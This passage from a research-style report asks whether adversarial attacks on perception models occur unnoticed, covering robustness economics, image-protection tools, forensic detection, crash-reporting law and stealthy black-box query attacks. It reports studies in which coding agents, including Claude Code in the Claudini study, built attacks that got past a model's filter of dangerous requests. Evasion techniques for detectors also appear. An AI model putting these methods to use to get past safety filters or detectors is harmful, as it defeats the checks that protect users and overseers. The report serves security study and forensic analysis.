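Visible changes are more of a problem for attackers in person than online. A phisher can blur a logo because many victims don't look closely, but a border guard would question someone who covered their face. An optimized pattern is most useful where a model classifies the scene and a person also sees it, as long as the pattern looks innocent to that person. The large, colourful patterns in most physical demonstrations don't clearly look innocent.

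The defender's calculation also changes. Raff and colleagues work out when a company should replace an ordinary model with a robust one, which is harder to fool but usually less accurate on normal inputs. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that no attack fools the robust one beyond its normal error rate. If all errors cost the same, the break-even point is

z = A × p

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company gives up. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. This ignores the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily require 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

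Most companies therefore have little reason to switch, and a robust model may not stop someone from deleting a logo anyway. But if an error caused by an attacker costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the same reasoning gives

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

At ten times the cost, the company could give up about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. A crash is much more expensive than a spam message, so a carmaker could have good reason to defend against attacks that a website ignores. The carmaker would still need evidence about p, and there are no confirmed cases of optimized attacks on cars from which to estimate it.

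### Perturbations at the click of a button

Ordinary people already use optimized perturbations when software computes them. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released three free tools that do this. Fawkes (2020) alters photographs of a person's face before the person posts them, so that a recognizer trained on them learns a misleading version of the face. Glaze (2023) protects artists from image generators that copy their style. Nightshade (2024) is more aggressive and is designed to make a generator learn false associations, such as drawing a cat when someone asks for a dog.

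Glaze makes a version of the artwork in another style, then adjusts the original's pixels until a model produces similar numbers for both. It limits the changes so that the artwork still looks much the same to a person. The artist only has to choose a few settings and wait. Nightshade had about 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and Glaze has had millions, so a lack of mathematical skill doesn't stop people from using this kind of tool once somebody has written a good one.

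These tools are an imperfect precedent for crime because their users want to protect their own images, and the perturbations are meant to corrupt a model's training rather than fool a trained one. Artists also rarely find out whether the protection worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) that a company could defeat Fawkes by waiting for a better recognizer, because people can't change photographs that others have already collected.

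A criminal customer would notice failure much sooner, when the bank rejected the picture. A seller would therefore have to keep the program working as banks updated their models. Criminals rent out face-swap software, so a market for easy tools exists, but no known product makes adversarial patterns against cameras as easy to use.

### AI agents that write attacks

AI agents can now do some of the programming that such a product would need. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave agents the code of published defences for image classifiers and asked for adversarial examples that broke those defences. One agent defeated 75% of the simplified, homework-style defences but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model defeated 54% of the simplified defences and 21% of the real ones. Research code is often untidy, and an agent has to understand and adapt it before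 it can compute a useful gradient.

Those results come from early 2025 models. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so they can probably do more now than the results show.

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly modify and test algorithms for attacking language models. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against one model built to filter dangerous requests, they succeeded up to 40% of the time, compared with 10% or less for the existing algorithms. Attacks tuned on substitute models also worked every time on a model that the agent hadn't used, compared with 56% for the best earlier method.

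That is strong evidence that an agent can do skilled work on optimized attacks. But these attacks altered text, and the agent had full access to the models it developed them on. Neither experiment involved a printed pattern, a camera or a deployed perception system.

In the phishing illustration, if an agent cut the preparation from 20 days to one, the optimized attack would be more profitable from the first page. This assumes that half the pages still evaded the detector, which requires either a substitute model that closely matches it or useful outputs from the detector itself. An agent can't compute gradients on a model its user doesn't have. It could help train a substitute, but somebody would still have to photograph the printed pattern from a moving car or test it at the gate.

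Agents therefore remove much of the skill barrier for someone who has a copy of the model, and less of it for everyone else. They also make crude methods easier. An agent can write a program that recolours a thousand logos more easily than it can write one that trains a substitute detector, so a phisher with an agent may still choose to recolour logos.

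## Could such attacks have happened without being noticed?

A handful of optimized attacks could easily have gone unnoticed, especially in war or in frauds that a bank never examined closely. Hundreds of attacks on cars or face checks would be harder to miss, though how much harder depends on how often anyone investigates. The main American and European reporting rules do not cover most failures of perception systems.

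### Failures that look ordinary

A security camera that fails to detect a burglar sends no alert, so the owner has no reason to look at the footage until they notice something missing. Even then, the owner would probably blame the camera, because such cameras also miss people who aren't trying to hide.

Errors in face recognition are routine too. If an airport gate wrongly rejects 1% of 10,000 travellers a day, staff deal with 100 rejections, and one more from a traveller wearing a computed pattern wouldn't stand out. A false match attracts even less attention, because the gate opens and nobody complains. A victim of bank fraud may complain months later, but the bank can refund the money without finding out how the face check failed.

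On the road, an attack can look like litter or vandalism. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) notes that stickers on real signs are fairly common and that nobody rushes to remove them. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) describes computed patches that can pass for scrawls or logos. In *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), the attacker optimizes only the position of a plain black or white sticker, so an examiner would find nothing odd about the sticker itself. A research classifier still misread signs with up to 90% confidence.

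*Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim, 2024) replaced the sticker with a leaf, which an attacker could claim had fallen from a nearby tree. Software pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto photographs of five signs, trying a grid of positions, several sizes and eight angles. It found a placement that fooled the classifier for 10 of the 15 combinations of sign and leaf. With any of the three leaves, the classifier labelled a merge sign a pedestrian crossing with about 97% confidence, but no leaf worked on the yield sign. The test used a small research model and digital leaves, but if the method works outdoors, the leaf could blow away before anyone investigates.

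Armies have good reasons to keep quiet about whether an attack worked. An army whose pattern fools an enemy model wants the enemy to keep using that model, and the enemy doesn't want to reveal which pattern made its drones miss their targets.

### Telling a computed patch from graffiti

Several research teams have tried to work out from an altered picture how somebody made it. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, used pixel statistics to identify the attack method and estimate its settings. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), which DARPA funded, describes how to recover the perturbation by training a network to remove it. Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, trained networks to recognize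 which algorithm had produced a perturbation, and suggested that the risk of being identified could deter attackers.

This work mainly concerns fine changes to digital files, and printing destroys much of that detail. Patch detectors are closer to what the officer needs. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists several, including one based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are. An optimized patch is often a dense jumble of colours, so it may score high, but layers of spray paint might too. A plain white sticker would score very low. No known study has tested whether an examiner can tell an optimized patch from real graffiti.

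The best evidence would come from testing the sticker on the car's own model and comparing it with ordinary graffiti, rather than with random patterns as in the first section. An ordinary tag would have a 1 in 300 chance of lowering the model's score more than photographs of 299 other tags of the same size. If a sticker from the scene of a crash ranked first, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't ordinary graffiti. The evidence would be much weaker if police had tested 300 stickers from all over the city, because they would expect about one to rank first by luck.

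Few investigators could run this test today. They would need the version of the carmaker's model that the car was running and some reason to suspect the sticker. A patch that works only under a laser, like the one in L-HAWK, would also seem harmless unless they knew to reproduce the laser.

### What companies have to report

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers systems that do all the driving, such as those in robotaxis, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays attentive. The order applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

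A company must report a crash within five days if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an air bag goes off. For systems that do all the driving, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and most smaller crashes go into a monthly report.

These criteria don't depend on the cause of a crash, so the order would cover one caused by an adversarial patch even if the company didn't know about the patch. But a company doesn't have to report that a car missed a stop sign without hitting anything, although NHTSA says it can investigate such events by other means. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold parts of its written account of a crash, and that account is probably where it would mention a strange sticker.

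The EU's AI Act creates a wider reporting duty on paper. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or 10 days if somebody died, and then investigate. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes, which could preserve the model investigators need to test a suspected adversarial sticker. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide, says serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

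The Act has large gaps, however. It mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval law, and it excludes military systems. Its high-risk list includes systems that pick a face out of a crowd, but not those that only verify a customer's identity. The list therefore omits most of the face checks that criminals are known to have attacked.

The Article 73 duty has probably had little effect so far. It was due to start in August 2026, but it applies only to high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for biometrics to December 2027 and those for AI in many regulated products to August 2028.

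| Event | US crash order | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi misses a patched stop sign and hits nothing | No report | Mostly outside |
| The robotaxi hits a cyclist | Report within five days | Mostly outside |
| A car on a Level 2 system dents another car's bumper | No report | Mostly outside |
| A fraudster passes a bank's face check | Outside | Outside if the check only verifies identity |
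| A wanted person fools a police face-recognition camera | Outside | From December 2027, if serious harm follows |
| A military drone misses a painted truck | Outside | Outside |

### Rejected attempts

Attackers leave traces too, some of them hard to avoid. An attacker who can't see inside a model may have to send it many inputs, many of which the model will reject. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, counted these "flagged" queries for attacks that learn only the model's final decision. Such an attack typically starts from a picture the model allows and changes it towards the forbidden picture the attacker wants to post. The model flags each attempt that goes too far.

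The table gives the median number of queries needed to find a small change that fools a standard image classifier. Some attacks limited the total change across the picture, and others limited the largest change to any one colour value.

| Attack | Limit on | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Total change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | Total change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
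| Sign-OPT | Total change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Total change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change | 328 | 244 (74%) |

An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by sending more queries overall. Suppose 100 small steps separate an allowed picture from a forbidden one. A search that halves the range each time finds the boundary in about seven queries, and the model flags three or four of them. A search that moves one step at a time from the allowed picture can take up to 100 queries, but the model flags only the last one.

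Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to make a stealthier version of RayS, then tried both versions on a commercial detector of nudity and adult content. For a typical picture, the original needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the stealthier version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so the researchers estimated that an attacker on such a platform would need about 25 accounts for the original attack and 12 for the stealthier one. If a bank locked an account after five failed face checks, 79 failures would take 16 accounts, which a fraud team could well notice.

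But those failures would be in the bank's private logs, so someone would have to study the logs and publish the result. An attacker can also avoid most of the failures. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an attack computed on a substitute model sends no flagged queries, though it is less likely to work. Training the substitute on the target's answers would produce some flagged queries. Someone who owns the same model of phone or car as the victim can test an attack in private.

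### Stickers, crashes and advertisements

A physical pattern stays at the scene until somebody removes it. *TPatch* (2024) points out that another car may reveal it before the intended victim arrives. The attacker can reduce the risk of discovery by using a triggered patch like L-HAWK's or by removing the sticker right after the attack. An attacker who wears the pattern, such as a burglar in a patterned shirt, doesn't leave it at the scene.

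Serious crashes get much more attention than missed signs. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, and federal investigators published details of how the car's software classified her. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the software detected her about six seconds before the collision but kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown". A similar record from a crash at a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it could show when the model stopped detecting the sign.

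A record of erratic classifications wouldn't prove an attack, because the Uber car's classifications were erratic before its crash even though nobody had attacked it. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses that crash to show how hard it is to find the component at fault, and suggests asking what would have happened if one component had worked correctly. If investigators suspected an adversarial patch on a sign, they could replay the recorded video with the patch digitally removed and check whether the model then detects the sign.

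*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes how different attacks affect a vehicle's steering, computing load and response time. Records of these effects might help investigators tell an attack on the camera from a break-in to the car's network. But *The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) warns that an attacker, or even the owner, may have altered or deleted the data. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) notes that finding a "probable cause" takes less proof than a conviction, so an inquiry may also stop before anyone proves a crime.

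Criminal markets are easier to watch because sellers have to advertise. Security companies read the advertisements for face-swap software, for example, but no known advertisement offers computed patterns for fooling cameras. This is fairly good evidence against a mass market, but weak evidence that no army or gang makes such patterns for its own use.

### How many attacks could stay hidden?

The balance between these arguments depends on how likely each attack is to become a confirmed case. If that chance is c, and N attacks happen independently, the probability of having no confirmed case is

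(1 − c)ᴺ

| Chance c per attack | No confirmed case after 10 attacks | No confirmed case after 100 attacks | Attacks needed to push this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | Below 0.1% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by c. Nobody has measured c, but it is the product of the chances that somebody notices the failure, keeps the input, tests it, identifies the attacker and publishes the evidence. The figures below are invented, but the differences between the rows are probably realistic.

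| Attack | Somebody notices | Somebody keeps and tests the input | Attacker identified, evidence published | c | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched sign, fatal crash | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5% | 21 |
| Patched sign, no crash | 5% | 5% | 20% | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| Bank fraud | 50% | 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 598 |
| Pattern on a military truck | 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.08% | 3,744 |

The lack of confirmed cases is much stronger evidence against fatal attacks on cars than against adversarial camouflage in war. A fatal crash leaves a wreck, and investigators publish what they find. A bank usually notices missing money, but it can trace the payments without testing whether the picture that passed its face check was adversarial. On a battlefield, the camouflaged object may burn, and both armies keep their results secret.

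The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare when c, the chance that an attack produces a confirmed case, is uncertain. Suppose c is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The chance that 100 attacks produce no confirmed case is nearly zero if c is 10% and about 90% if c is 0.1%, which averages to 45%. Using the average value of c, about 5%, would wrongly make that outcome seem very unlikely.

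The attacks may also not be independent. If one gang commits 50 frauds with the same program, police who seize the program could confirm all 50 at once, but if they never find it, all 50 may stay hidden. The gang therefore counts here as closer to one attack than to 50. Recent attacks should also count for less, because cases take time to reach the public. The Shanghai invoice scheme began in 2018, but prosecutors did not announce the case until 2021.

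If each attack independently has a 1% chance of being confirmed (c = 1%), the chance of having no confirmed cases is 0.7% after 500 attacks and 95% after five. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore about 145 times as likely if there have been five attacks as if there have been 500. It hardly helps distinguish five attacks from none, because the chance of having no confirmed cases is 95% with five attacks and 100% with none.

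### "We cannot prove it (yet)"

On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". That describes the evidence better than their paper's title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which sounds like a finding that none do.

Suppose 10% of the phishing pages the researchers sorted by tactic had been optimized. If they could recognize every optimized page, the chance of finding none among 100 pages would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If they could recognize only one in 20, the chance would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The second figure is probably closer to their situation, since they had only the finished pages.
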